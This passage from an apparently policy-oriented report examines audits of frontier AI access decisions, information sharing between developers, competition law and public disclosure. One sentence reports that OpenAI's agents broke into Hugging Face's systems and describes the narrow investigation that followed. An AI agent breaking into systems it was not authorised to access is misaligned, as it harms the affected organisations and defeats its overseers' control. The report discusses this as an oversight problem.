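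### What staff may tell an evaluator

Some of the most important facts about an access decision may never be logged. If an executive hints that a certain customer should be approved quickly, the auditor will probably learn of it only from the person who heard the hint. That person needs to know whether they are allowed to tell the auditor.

A dispute at OpenAI has made this less certain. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests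 before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. All three feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the policies and what the researchers shared. If OpenAI's account is right, staff need clearer instructions on how to pass information to an evaluator. If the researchers are right, staff also need protection from managers who dislike what they say. OpenAI's November arrangements include a protocol for discussions with employees, which may help.

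An audit agreement should list the subjects any employee may discuss with the auditor and provide a secure way to hand over documents. It should let the auditor interview staff without a manager present and forbid the company from punishing anyone for answers on those subjects. The company could still keep passwords and unrepaired software flaws off the list. For problems outside the agreed subjects, Brundage and colleagues recommend a protected channel for whistleblowers.

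### When the evaluator needs access too

Evaluators such as METR and Apollo need developers' models to do their work, so they could lose their next project over a harsh report. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Taken literally, the condition on operational dependence is hard for any embedded evaluator to meet, because it depends on the company for access.

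Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any powers it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

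The strongest point is that the company can revoke evaluators' access. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisors home if it dislikes their findings. The social ties are a reason for caution, though METR's November report is some sign that they haven't kept its evaluators quiet, because it opens by saying that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence.

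Even a well-intentioned evaluator can do little under a narrow agreement. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, Goyal and colleagues note. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

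Auditing access records creates a further conflict because the log also covers the evaluator. If METR audited Anthropic's log, it would see Anthropic's reasons for admitting METR and perhaps for passing over METR's competitors. Someone else should audit those entries. The developer could also guarantee an evaluator's access for a fixed term and end it early only with a written explanation to the board. Refusing payment, as Transluce has done for its pilot, removes one source of pressure, but the evaluator still needs access.

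### Regulators, security agencies and legislatures

A regulator with legal powers can audit a developer without the developer's consent. The EU's AI Office can examine several developers and compare how they treat similar applicants, which an evaluator working inside one company can't do. But it can use its powers only for the purposes the AI Act allows, and it must protect the trade secrets it sees.

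A security agency is better placed to judge a warning that an applicant works for a hostile intelligence service. But in the United States, government officials may have helped choose the recipients. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director both sets the capability threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The NSA would have the same conflict of interest if it audited a list of trusted partners it had helped select.

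The federation suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't need the developers' money. The proposal is about assessing models, but the same centres could audit classified access decisions. They would be less independent of the government, which funds them, than of the developers.

A legislature's watchdog is the best choice for checking the government's part in deciding who gets access. In the United States this is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress and publishes most of its reports. It could ask the Commerce Department how it compiled Annex A, the June list of organisations allowed to use Mythos 5, and whether anyone lobbied for a place. The GAO's powers over private companies are mostly limited to those that receive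 federal money, so it usually couldn't use a developer's own files to compare two applicants.

The GAO's head serves a single 15-year term, which gives some protection from political pressure. But Congress sets the GAO's budget, and a majority that doesn't want an investigation can choose not to request one. The White House can also resist. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed the GAO's lawsuit to learn whom Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force had consulted. A request for the list of trusted partners could meet similar opposition.

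### An audit in four steps

None of the five can check everything alone. A sensible division would have the internal team compare accounts and closures throughout the year. An outside auditor would repeat those checks annually and also examine the developer's judgement in individual cases. The watchdog would follow up any government requests in the log.

In this invented example, an outside auditor examines six months of a developer's access decisions. Before starting, the auditor collects every version of the admission rules in force during those months. It also collects lists of live accounts compiled independently of the register, and the applications that came in through the website, by email and by staff nomination.

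The auditor first checks whether the log is complete by tracing live accounts back to decisions, then applications forward to their outcomes. Suppose the developer received 412 applications, the log has decisions on 397, and nine applicants are still waiting. That leaves six unaccounted for. Three are duplicates. In the other three cases, an employee told the applicant by phone that there was no point in continuing, and the developer should have logged these as refusals.

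Two reviewers next check whether decisions followed the criteria. They read 60 files with the outcomes hidden and apply the rule in force when each decision was made. They disagree with the developer in seven cases. The developer approved five applicants who didn't meet the rule and refused two who did. It had logged three of the five approvals as exceptions and given reasons, which leaves four decisions unexplained. The reviewers also phone some of the applicants' references.

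The auditor then compares similar applicants with each other, because staff can follow the rule and still demand more proof from some applicants than from others, as the manager did with Pellam. To check whether having a sponsor inside the company helped, the auditor finds 40 pairs of applicants with similar evidence, one with a sponsor and one without. In 28 pairs, both applicants got the same answer. In the other 12, only the sponsored applicant succeeded in ten pairs and only the unsponsored applicant in two.

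If sponsorship made no difference, each of those 12 pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. Twelve tosses can come out in 2¹², or 4,096, ways. Sponsored applicants win exactly ten times in 66 of them, eleven times in 12, and all twelve times in one. The chance of at least ten wins is therefore:

(66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 ≈ 0.019

A result with a 2% chance of arising by luck deserves investigation, but it doesn't prove favouritism. Sponsors may choose applicants with strengths that aren't recorded in the files. The auditor should read all 12 pairs in full and compare how much evidence staff requested and how long they took. It should also choose which groups to compare before it sees any results. If it makes 20 comparisons, such as by company size, country and past spending, one will probably look suspicious by chance.

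Research on AI models gives some guidance on what the auditor needs for this step. Goyal and colleagues tested automated auditors with different amounts of model access, data and computing power. More data and computing power helped more than deeper access when the auditors estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. Deep access was decisive when they had to detect whether the developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different input.

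The researchers mostly used small models trained for the purpose and did not test logs, so the comparison with access records is only an analogy. It suggests that an auditor looking for unequal treatment should ask for more files before asking for deeper access to the model. But if the developer might have doctored the files, more of them won't help, and the auditor needs access to the systems that hold the originals.

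Finally, the auditor checks whether access ended on time. Forty-eight grants expired or lost approval during the six months. The auditor compares the time each should have ended with the last successful login on every channel. The developer closed 41 accounts within a day and five more within a week. The remaining two, both at a reseller, stayed open for 19 and 33 days. The activity log that would show what their users did in that time may already be gone. Gomez and colleagues describe nearly the same problem in their sample audit finding, where a company deletes important data before it can investigate an incident. The auditor in their example recommends keeping records of flagged sessions for longer, such as 90 days.

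Access can also end too early. The auditor should compare each early withdrawal with the conditions in the original grant and check whether customers who criticised the developer lost access more often than others.

The developer should get a chance to correct factual errors before the report is final. Brundage and colleagues suggest documenting the developer's objections and, where appropriate, including them in the final record so readers can see how the auditor dealt with them. They also want audit conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. OpenAI and Anthropic both reorganised their tiers during 2026, so an audit of the old rules would have revealed little about decisions under the new ones.

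### Who should set the criteria

An audit tests whether a developer followed its rules, so a developer with bad rules can still pass. For example, a developer could easily follow a rule that only its ten largest customers may apply for access, and do so consistently.

One argument for having an outside body set the criteria is that they affect which companies, hospitals and countries can defend themselves, and a developer's staff have no public mandate to decide that. Even a modest aim such as "admit credible defenders first" involves political judgement. An American developer might start with the firms that American consumers rely on, while people in a smaller country might put their own government's cybersecurity agency first. If two rival governments in one country both asked for access, the developer would have to decide which one was legitimate. A developer that writes its own rules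 can also change them to admit a favoured applicant that doesn't qualify.

The Federation of American Scientists wants the US standards agency, NIST, to publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency. The criteria would vary with an organisation's function. Published criteria would give an auditor something to test, which the executive order doesn't do. They would also make it harder for an administration to favour its political allies, as in Conner's hypothetical about the two party committees. However, NIST is not fully independent, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which ordered the suspension of Anthropic's models in June.

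Access criteria set by an outside body have drawbacks. The developer is the first to learn what a new model can do, and a public body might take months to respond. A mistake in a shared rule would affect every developer. Under separate rules, an applicant rejected by one company can try another. For instance, one applicant who failed OpenAI's automated verification had passed Anthropic's immediately.

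Splitting the task would avoid some of these problems. An outside body could decide which grounds for approval or refusal are legitimate, what evidence developers may demand and whether they must explain their decisions to applicants. Developers could then set and publish the technical limits. In the hospital example, the outside body might require that suppliers of essential medical software qualify if they fix serious flaws promptly. The developer could define "promptly" as 30 days and later raise the limit to 45, which would admit both Wardlight and Pellam.

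## Sharing records between companies and governments

Each developer's decision log covers only its own applicants. If Anthropic withdraws a customer's access for misuse, OpenAI may never hear of it, and the customer can apply there the next day. Being able to apply to a second developer protects applicants from one company's mistakes, but it also gives dishonest customers another chance to get access.

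### What developers already exchange

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit funded by the AI industry, runs the best-known channel for sharing information between rival developers. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all six signed a voluntary agreement dating from March 2025. *FMF Information Sharing* explains that the agreement covers flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, meaning unauthorised attempts to access or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

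*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update from the Frontier Model Forum, reports that members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, better safety protocols and information about security flaws. The Forum also planned a trial with developers outside its membership. Just Security points out that neither SpaceXAI nor any startup is a member.

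Access decisions aren't among the three categories. The Forum's examples of threats include "potential threat actors", which could cover a customer who tried to break a model's safeguards. But a decision to refuse an applicant for fixing flaws too slowly wouldn't fit any category.

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as detecting threats, testing models and improving safeguards. The list includes profiling threat actors but not vetting applicants, so a company that refused an applicant because of a rival's tip might be breaching the agreement. The Forum kept the scope narrow so that members get information they can act on and have a reason to keep contributing. Sharing access decisions would probably need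 a new agreement.

### One removed customer, four designs

In this invented case, Alder is an American developer and Birch is a French one. Tarnside Security, a British firm, uses Alder's restricted model to find weak points in its clients' systems by attacking them with the clients' permission. On 4 May Alder discovers that Tarnside has used the model to get into the payroll system of a port operator. The operator isn't on Tarnside's client list, so Alder withdraws Tarnside's access. On 1 June Lowfell Labs, which Tarnside owns, applies to Birch without mentioning its parent company.

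No developer or government has announced a system for sharing access decisions, so the four designs in the table are hypothetical. All four assume that developers record the same fields in the same format.

| Design | What developers send | Who sees it | How errors are corrected | What a breach exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to each developer's own government | Every grant, refusal and withdrawal, with reasons | Officials in that country and any government they share with | The developer files a correction, and officials must pass it on | One country's customers and rejected applicants |
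| One central register | The same, plus ownership details | The neutral body's staff, and developers checking an applicant | The body changes one entry and notifies everyone who looked it up | Every developer's customers and rejected applicants |
| Separate records and approved queries | An answer about one organisation, when another developer asks | The two developers involved | The developer that made the entry corrects it and tells earlier askers | One developer's records and the questions it has received |
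| Alert hub | Withdrawals for misuse only: name, registration number, date and type of misuse | Every developer that subscribes | The sender cancels the alert and each recipient confirms | A list of organisations accused of misuse |

If developers report to their own governments, Alder's report goes to Washington and Birch's to Paris. Neither government can connect Tarnside with Lowfell unless they exchange data. Even if both developers were American, an official would have to notice the connection and decide to warn Birch. The Forum calls this one-way notice "incident reporting" and distinguishes it from "information sharing", in which participants learn from each other. Reports to a government are more useful for supervision, because officials could compare how several developers treat similar applicants. These reports would also give officials a full list of the models' users, which is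 a risk where the government has already tried to influence who gets access.

The central register is the most likely to catch Lowfell, because the neutral body can link subsidiaries to their parents once for everyone. When Birch enters Lowfell's registration number, it sees Tarnside's withdrawal and asks Lowfell to explain. But Birch's sales staff could also use the register to look up Alder's customers and offer them a discount, so the body should release a record only when the applicant has signed a consent form that names Birch. The body would also need to be independent of any government that helps choose recipients, so a White House programme such as the Gold Eagle clearinghouse would be a poor host.

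If Alder and Birch keep separate records, Birch asks Alder whether it has ever withdrawn access from Lowfell, and Alder truthfully answers no. Birch gets a useful answer only if it finds out who owns Lowfell and asks about the owner too. Alder also learns from each question that Lowfell is looking for a model, and could try to win the business itself.

The alert hub sends Birch a warning about Tarnside on 5 May, almost a month before Lowfell applies. Birch again has to look up Lowfell's owner to connect the two companies. Alder could list Tarnside's subsidiaries in the alert, but that would cast suspicion on companies that had done nothing wrong. The hub shares much less than the other designs because it leaves out satisfied customers and ordinary refusals. It would therefore also leave out an applicant that Alder had turned down for sending a forged certificate, unless it added a category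 for fraud.

Suppose Alder was wrong. On 20 June Tarnside produces a contract showing that the port operator's parent company had hired it to test the whole group, including payroll. Alder restores access, but Birch has already refused Lowfell, and correcting the shared record doesn't reverse that decision. If Birch noted the alert's reference number in its own log, it can find and reopen every decision that relied on the alert. Under the first design, Tarnside might not even know which governments had received the accusation. Having every shared record expire after a set period, such as 12 months, would limit the damage when a correction never arrives.

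The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, is a precedent for the alert hub. Hurel and colleagues suggest it as a model for sharing information about access-related security incidents, and credit it with helping to coordinate industry action, common standards and talks with governments. Members share hashes of terrorist images and videos, and each decides what to remove from its own service. A false alert about a customer would be harder to catch than a false hash. A GIFCT member that finds a match can watch the video before removing it, but Birch can't see what Tarnside did with Alder's model, so it would have to trust Alder's judgement or ask for the evidence.

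### Finding shared names without sharing lists

Private set intersection lets two parties find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. Exchanging ordinary hashes wouldn't achieve this because either side could guess the names behind them, and if each side added its own secret salt, identical names would no longer match. In one common solution, each party uses a secret number as an exponent.

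It works because (xᵃ)ᵇ equals (xᵇ)ᵃ, so the order of the exponents makes no difference. In this toy version, both parties divide every result by 47 and keep only the remainder. A public rule turns each name into a number, so Tarnside becomes 8 and Lowfell becomes 2. Alder's secret number is 5 and Birch's is 7. Birch has looked up Lowfell's owner in the British company register and wants to check both names.

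1. Birch raises 8 and 2 to the power 7 and sends Alder the remainders, 12 and 34.
2. Alder raises those to the power 5 and returns the remainders in the same order, 14 and 7.
3. Alder has removed two customers, Tarnside (8) and another firm (6). It raises these numbers to the power 5 and sends Birch the remainders, 9 and 21, in random order.
4. Birch raises those to the power 7 and gets 14 and 37.

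The number 14 appears in both of the lists Birch now holds, in Tarnside's position. Birch therefore knows that Alder has removed Tarnside but has no entry for Lowfell. Birch can't tell which firm the number 37 stands for. Alder has learned only that Birch checked two names.

With numbers this small, Birch could work out Alder's secret by trying every possibility. Real systems use far larger numbers or elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could break either kind of system, so a developer starting now should choose a method designed to resist quantum attacks.

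The mathematics doesn't stop anyone from lying about what is on their list. Birch could enter 10,000 companies that never applied to it and find out which of them Alder had removed. A neutral body could prevent this by checking each application and signing the names in it. Alder's software would then reject any name without a signature. The method also finds only exact matches, so both sides should enter registration numbers instead of names. A match doesn't include an explanation, so Birch would still have to ask Alder or Tarnside what happened.

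### Competition law

Competition law makes it risky for rivals to exchange information about customers, because they could use it to divide the market. Agreeing to refuse the same customer, which American lawyers call a group boycott, is also risky. Alder and Birch can each refuse Lowfell for their own reasons, but they may break the law if they agree that neither will serve it.

Older cases suggest that a narrow exchange can be lawful. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the US Supreme Court let cement makers share lists of overdue accounts and information that helped them detect fraud by building contractors. Each company still decided for itself whom to supply. In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice held that a shared register of borrowers' debts generally doesn't restrict competition if the market isn't highly concentrated, lenders can't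 identify each other from the entries, and all lenders can use it on equal terms.

A register for frontier AI would fail the test of concentration, because only a few companies sell these models. It could also fail the test of anonymity, since an entry about a restricted cyber model might point to one of two developers. Failing these tests wouldn't automatically make the register illegal, but the companies would have to show that its benefits justified it. The alert hub is easier to defend if it carries no prices, volumes or names of customers in good standing, doesn't recommend refusing a customer, and is open to new developers.

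Companies want clearer rules before they try sharing records. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, told a House subcommittee on 4 June that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export-control law allow (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Companies can ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an opinion on a plan, but an answer often takes months, according to Just Security. That is too slow during an attack, but companies planning a permanent alert hub could wait that long before opening it. The two agencies are updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

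Congress is considering the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would give companies some protection. Its sponsors want AI companies to share information about security threats and coordinate their responses, with a focus on foreign companies that copy American models through distillation, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office. A summary by PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, describes the protection as a defence that a company could raise if sued. The company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for security, and the Attorney General could still seek an injunction.

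A similarly worded amendment, submitted in June to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), ruled out boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information. Under that wording, Alder could perhaps warn Birch about Tarnside, but the two could not agree to refuse Tarnside. A 2015 law already lets companies share cyber-threat information without antitrust liability, though ArcaMax reported that political objections had helped delay its long-term renewal. That law is mainly about technical signs of an attack, so a record of a customer's removal would not fit easily within it.

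Politics has made the companies' position harder. A September lawsuit accused four developers of illegally agreeing to slow AI development (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation while seeking an antitrust exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the exemption request "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

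These disputes are about slowing development, which restricts competition far more than a warning about one customer does. Lawyers also disagree about how much new protection companies need. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller), a competition lawyer argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of experts about coordinated slowdowns. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in official guidance, and one warned that industries have often used safety to justify rules that harm competition. Large developers could do the same with access records by reporting a promising startup for "misuse" to keep it from getting the models it needs to compete.

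### Wrong matches and blacklists

Even a fairly accurate matching system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose Birch checks 2,000 applicants, ten of whom are connected to a customer that another developer removed. The system catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the other 1,990. Birch gets about 29 matches, and about 20 of them are wrong.

Matching by name alone is especially unreliable. The US credit agency TransUnion compared only first and last names when it checked consumers against a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other suspects. TransUnion marked thousands of innocent people as possible matches, and the resulting lawsuit reached the Supreme Court in 2021. Registration numbers prevent most such errors for companies. They help less with a freelance tester who has a common name, or with a subsidiary that was sold after the misuse to an owner who had nothing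 to do with it.

Secret lists are also easy to abuse. In 2009 Britain's data protection regulator found that more than 40 construction companies had used a private database with files on 3,213 workers, some of them listed for union activity or for complaining about safety. The workers couldn't correct files they didn't know about. An AI developer could similarly report a security researcher in retaliation for publishing an embarrassing flaw.

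The hub could reduce this risk by telling the customer about each alert and attaching the customer's reply. An independent reviewer could settle disputes within a fixed time, perhaps ten working days, and the hub could suspend developers whose alerts were often wrong. Birch should also treat a match as a reason to ask questions, not to refuse. Only a few developers offer these models, so an organisation that all of them refuse has nowhere else to get a comparable one.

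European data protection law adds duties when a record names a person. Birch would normally have to tell Lowfell's director within a month that it had received personal data from Alder. If the alert accused a named tester of a crime, the GDPR would allow Birch to process it only under official control or where the law authorised it, which could rule out sending it to Birch. An alert that names only a company avoids most of these problems, though naming a one-person company can still identify that person.

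Classified information is harder to share. If American officials secretly tell Alder that Tarnside works for a hostile state, Alder can't pass the warning to Birch, a French company. Alder could report that it had withdrawn Tarnside's access and give no reason, but then Birch couldn't check the finding and Tarnside couldn't answer it. The officials could instead inform the French government, which would decide what to tell Birch. That would be slow and would work only between governments that trust each other.

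Information that companies give to governments can also leak. Meserole asked for clarity on when the public could obtain sensitive information that companies had voluntarily given to government agencies. A developer that expects its customer list to be released through a records request will send officials as little as possible. The Forum similarly warns that companies will limit what they share if taking part in a sharing scheme triggers a duty to report to a regulator. A hub for developers should therefore be separate from any compulsory reporting system.

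### Common rules without common lists

Developers could agree on rules for access without exchanging names. Hurel and colleagues propose a shared framework with three pillars. They wrote it for outside evaluators, but much of it would also work for customers.

The pillar on language would give everyone the same terms for levels of access and show which level each kind of evaluation needs. The pillar on practice would set common standards for granting, securing, monitoring and revoking access. Evaluators would ask only for what their work required, and developers would build systems that make it technically difficult to take more. Developers and evaluators would agree in advance how to handle a breach or the unexpected discovery of a dangerous capability. Under the last pillar, learning from experience, they would collect data on which threats occurred and which controls worked, then revise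 the risk ratings. They would also share information about security incidents related to access, preferably through a coalition that included members from outside the industry.

In the RUSI commentary on the June directive, Louise Marie Hurel, lead author of the three-pillar proposal, argues for published common criteria as a defence against political pressure. Without them, each developer negotiates with the government alone, and one already in trouble with Washington has little power to refuse a request. Common criteria would give developers an industry-wide baseline to point to, which other governments could adapt. Formal standards usually take years and could come later, so Hurel suggests starting with a shared vocabulary and published criteria for what triggers a government review and what a "trusted partner" must show.

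Hurel concedes that a common standard wouldn't remove the pressure. It would have done little against the June directive, which was an order. A single standard would also give a government one document to influence instead of several companies, and Hurel worries that the White House and the developers might write it between themselves. If rival developers wrote it jointly, they would face the competition problem again. But published criteria would be much easier to defend than a shared customer list, because anyone could read them and object.

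Common rules could also have helped with Lowfell. Every developer could ask on its application form whether another developer had ever withdrawn access from the applicant, its owners or its subsidiaries. Lowfell would then have to disclose Tarnside's removal or lie in writing, and a lie would be a clear reason to refuse or withdraw its access. Adding the question would take almost no effort and wouldn't require rivals to share data. An applicant determined to lie could still go undetected until somebody checked the answer, so the question works best together with the alert hub.

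### Access for British, EU and NATO bodies

Allied governments have sought access to American models throughout 2026. The case of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, shows how little outsiders can learn from press reports about who has access. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that 30 members of the European Parliament called in May for the agency to get Mythos. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its models while Anthropic was still under pressure.

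Anthropic's invitation followed a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May. An ENISA official confirmed that the agency didn't yet have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements on the European side, a source told Agence Europe (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported that one open question was how far Anthropic's own access to EU systems would extend when European bodies used the model. The June directive therefore almost certainly interrupted negotiations.

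ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic's selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). It had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that ENISA didn't receive the newer Mythos 5.1. The Next Web noted that neither Anthropic nor the Commission had said which configuration the agency was testing. If the two sides had kept records in a common format, each could have checked the version, safeguards and start date against the other's.

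ENISA got access through a voluntary agreement, although The Next Web also treated it as an early example of the EU AI Act at work. The act gives the power to evaluate models to the Commission's AI Office. This affects the records, because a formal request under the act must include its legal basis and purpose, while the parties to a voluntary agreement choose what to write down.

*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain was among the few countries that could evaluate Mythos early on. That early access became less secure in September, when the White House asked for American reviews to come before British ones. *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (Hall), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the June expansion of Project Glasswing included NATO. Because NATO has 32 member countries and many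 separate agencies, an entry that listed only "NATO" wouldn't show which staff could use the model or whether they could share its findings with their own governments. Both questions would become urgent if an order barred particular nationalities.

None of the main international forums is publicly known to cover access records. Hurel and colleagues describe the network of government AI safety and security institutes as a way to support evaluations, and say that participants don't always share even their test methods. The G7 summit in France in June brought European leaders together with President Trump and AI executives, but RUSI reports that they didn't discuss the directive and reached no firm conclusions. The White House and Anthropic began work on a framework for judging how serious a model's flaws are, but that is a separate subject from access records.

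Britain's proposed Manchester Compact comes a little closer. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree on it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails: humans can tell when AI goes wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of "bad actors". Developers can hardly keep a restricted model from bad actors without knowing who has it, but the proposal doesn't mention records of access.

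The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and could include a common format for access records in them. A British law is unlikely to come first, because the government wants international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

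## How much of the record should be public

Auditors and officials can promise to keep a decision log confidential, but anything a developer publishes also reaches attackers, competitors and the applicants it turned down.

### The case for disclosure

De Mooy judges the federal review of new models by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions:

1. What makes a model subject to review?
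2. How long can the review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
3. Who decides which organisations get access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
5. What will the public learn, and when?

De Mooy considers the list of approved organisations the least examined part of the process. In August roughly 100 organisations had access, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. De Mooy calls this "an industrial policy without accountability" and expects researchers, small firms and civil society groups to lose out because they have no standing to negotiate.

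Four proposals in the article bear on access records. The first is to publish eligibility criteria. Under US export rules, thresholds such as encryption key lengths are already public, though the methods of assessment are classified. The second is to explain each decision in writing, including the evidence, reasoning and standard applied, and to allow an appeal to a different authority. De Mooy wants this for developers whose models officials restrict, but applicants who are refused access need it for the same reason.

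The third proposal is to publish yearly statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. The fourth is to notify the public promptly, and give the reasons, whenever a review ends in a restriction. If the reviewers failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end their authority unless Congress renewed it. De Mooy accepts that technical findings may stay classified, but not "the existence, duration, or outcome of the process itself".

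Conner worries about favouritism. Besides the example of the two party committees, Conner imagines, in an article for the Center for American Progress, a president blocking one company's model while letting a competitor release its own, perhaps one in which the president's family has invested. A public list of recipients would immediately expose favouritism between the parties, because only one party would be on it. It would be less useful for exposing favouritism between companies, since a delayed release can have innocent causes and outsiders would need to see the reasons. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and allow court review whenever an administration restricts a model.

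Secrecy can also make rules less effective. In September Axios reported that even the companies the White House had consulted were relying largely on memory for what the framework said. Semafor reported that people in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefing wouldn't volunteer for review because they knew too little about it.

### The case for secrecy

A public list, like a leaked register, would show thieves whose logins are most worth stealing. In the hospital example, an entry for Wardlight would reveal that a handful of engineers in Dublin can produce working attacks on software that 140 hospitals use. Someone who broke into Wardlight might gain access to both the model and the attacks.

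The list would also reveal who lacks the model. If a developer named every water company with access, an attacker could concentrate on the others, which are less likely to have found the flaws in their own systems. Listing dates and purposes would reveal more. An urgent grant of access to a hospital group suggests that the group knows it is under attack, and a grant to test one product suggests that the product may have unrepaired flaws.

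Customer lists are commercially valuable, and an entry can also reveal a customer's plans, such as which disease a drug company wants to study with a biology model before it has patented anything. Publishing refusals could do more damage. Giving "Repairs take 44 days" as the reason for refusing Pellam would warn its customers, but it would also show attackers how long a flaw in its software is likely to stay open. Firms with weak security might then stop applying, although they need the help most.

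Applicants can also game published criteria. If a company must repair serious flaws in a median of 30 days or less, it can relabel its slowest cases as minor. A hostile intelligence service could set up a front company that meets every requirement. But if the criteria are secret, honest applicants can't tell what is required, and a well-funded intelligence service may find out anyway. A developer can publish the criteria and keep its fraud checks secret.

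These dangers justify hiding a detailed list of infrastructure operators, but they hardly apply to annual totals or to the reasons a developer gives an applicant in private. They also don't apply equally to every organization. The launch partners in Project Glasswing and the 28 firms on OpenAI's Daybreak page were named publicly, and most of them sell technology or security services, so the publicity probably helped them.

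### The White House's reasons

The White House at first gave no substantive reason for keeping the framework private, and it didn't answer when Semafor asked for one. Fortune (2026) couldn't establish whether the motive was national security or a wish to avoid comment from outside researchers.

The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law on public access to government documents. It sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argues that the executive order classifies only the method for deciding which models are covered, and that officials had already shown the framework to private companies. The memorandum also lists people who had to act without seeing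 the rules, including California legislators voting on AI standards and businesses making irreversible investments.

The White House science office soon released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything of interest was blacked out, and that the pages revealed little except that two senior officials had taken part in the discussions. The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

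Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director, answering for itself and three other agencies, withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages and gave its formal grounds on 30 October. One was the seven-page framework, and another was a draft executive order that discussed legal authority. The other 28 were emails and a letter telling AI companies which trusted partners had clearance for early access to a covered model.

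For those 28 records, the government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and commercial confidentiality. It said the partners' names came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. For the framework, it again cited national security and the 2015 law, along with the exemption that protects internal deliberations and legal advice.

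Commercial confidentiality is a good reason to withhold an ordinary customer's name but not the selection criteria, and the government didn't claim it for the framework. The national security claim is harder to judge. That exemption covers only information that officials have formally classified, but a White House official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials can sometimes classify a document after someone requests it, so both statements may have been accurate when they were made. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the grounds for withholding by 6 November.

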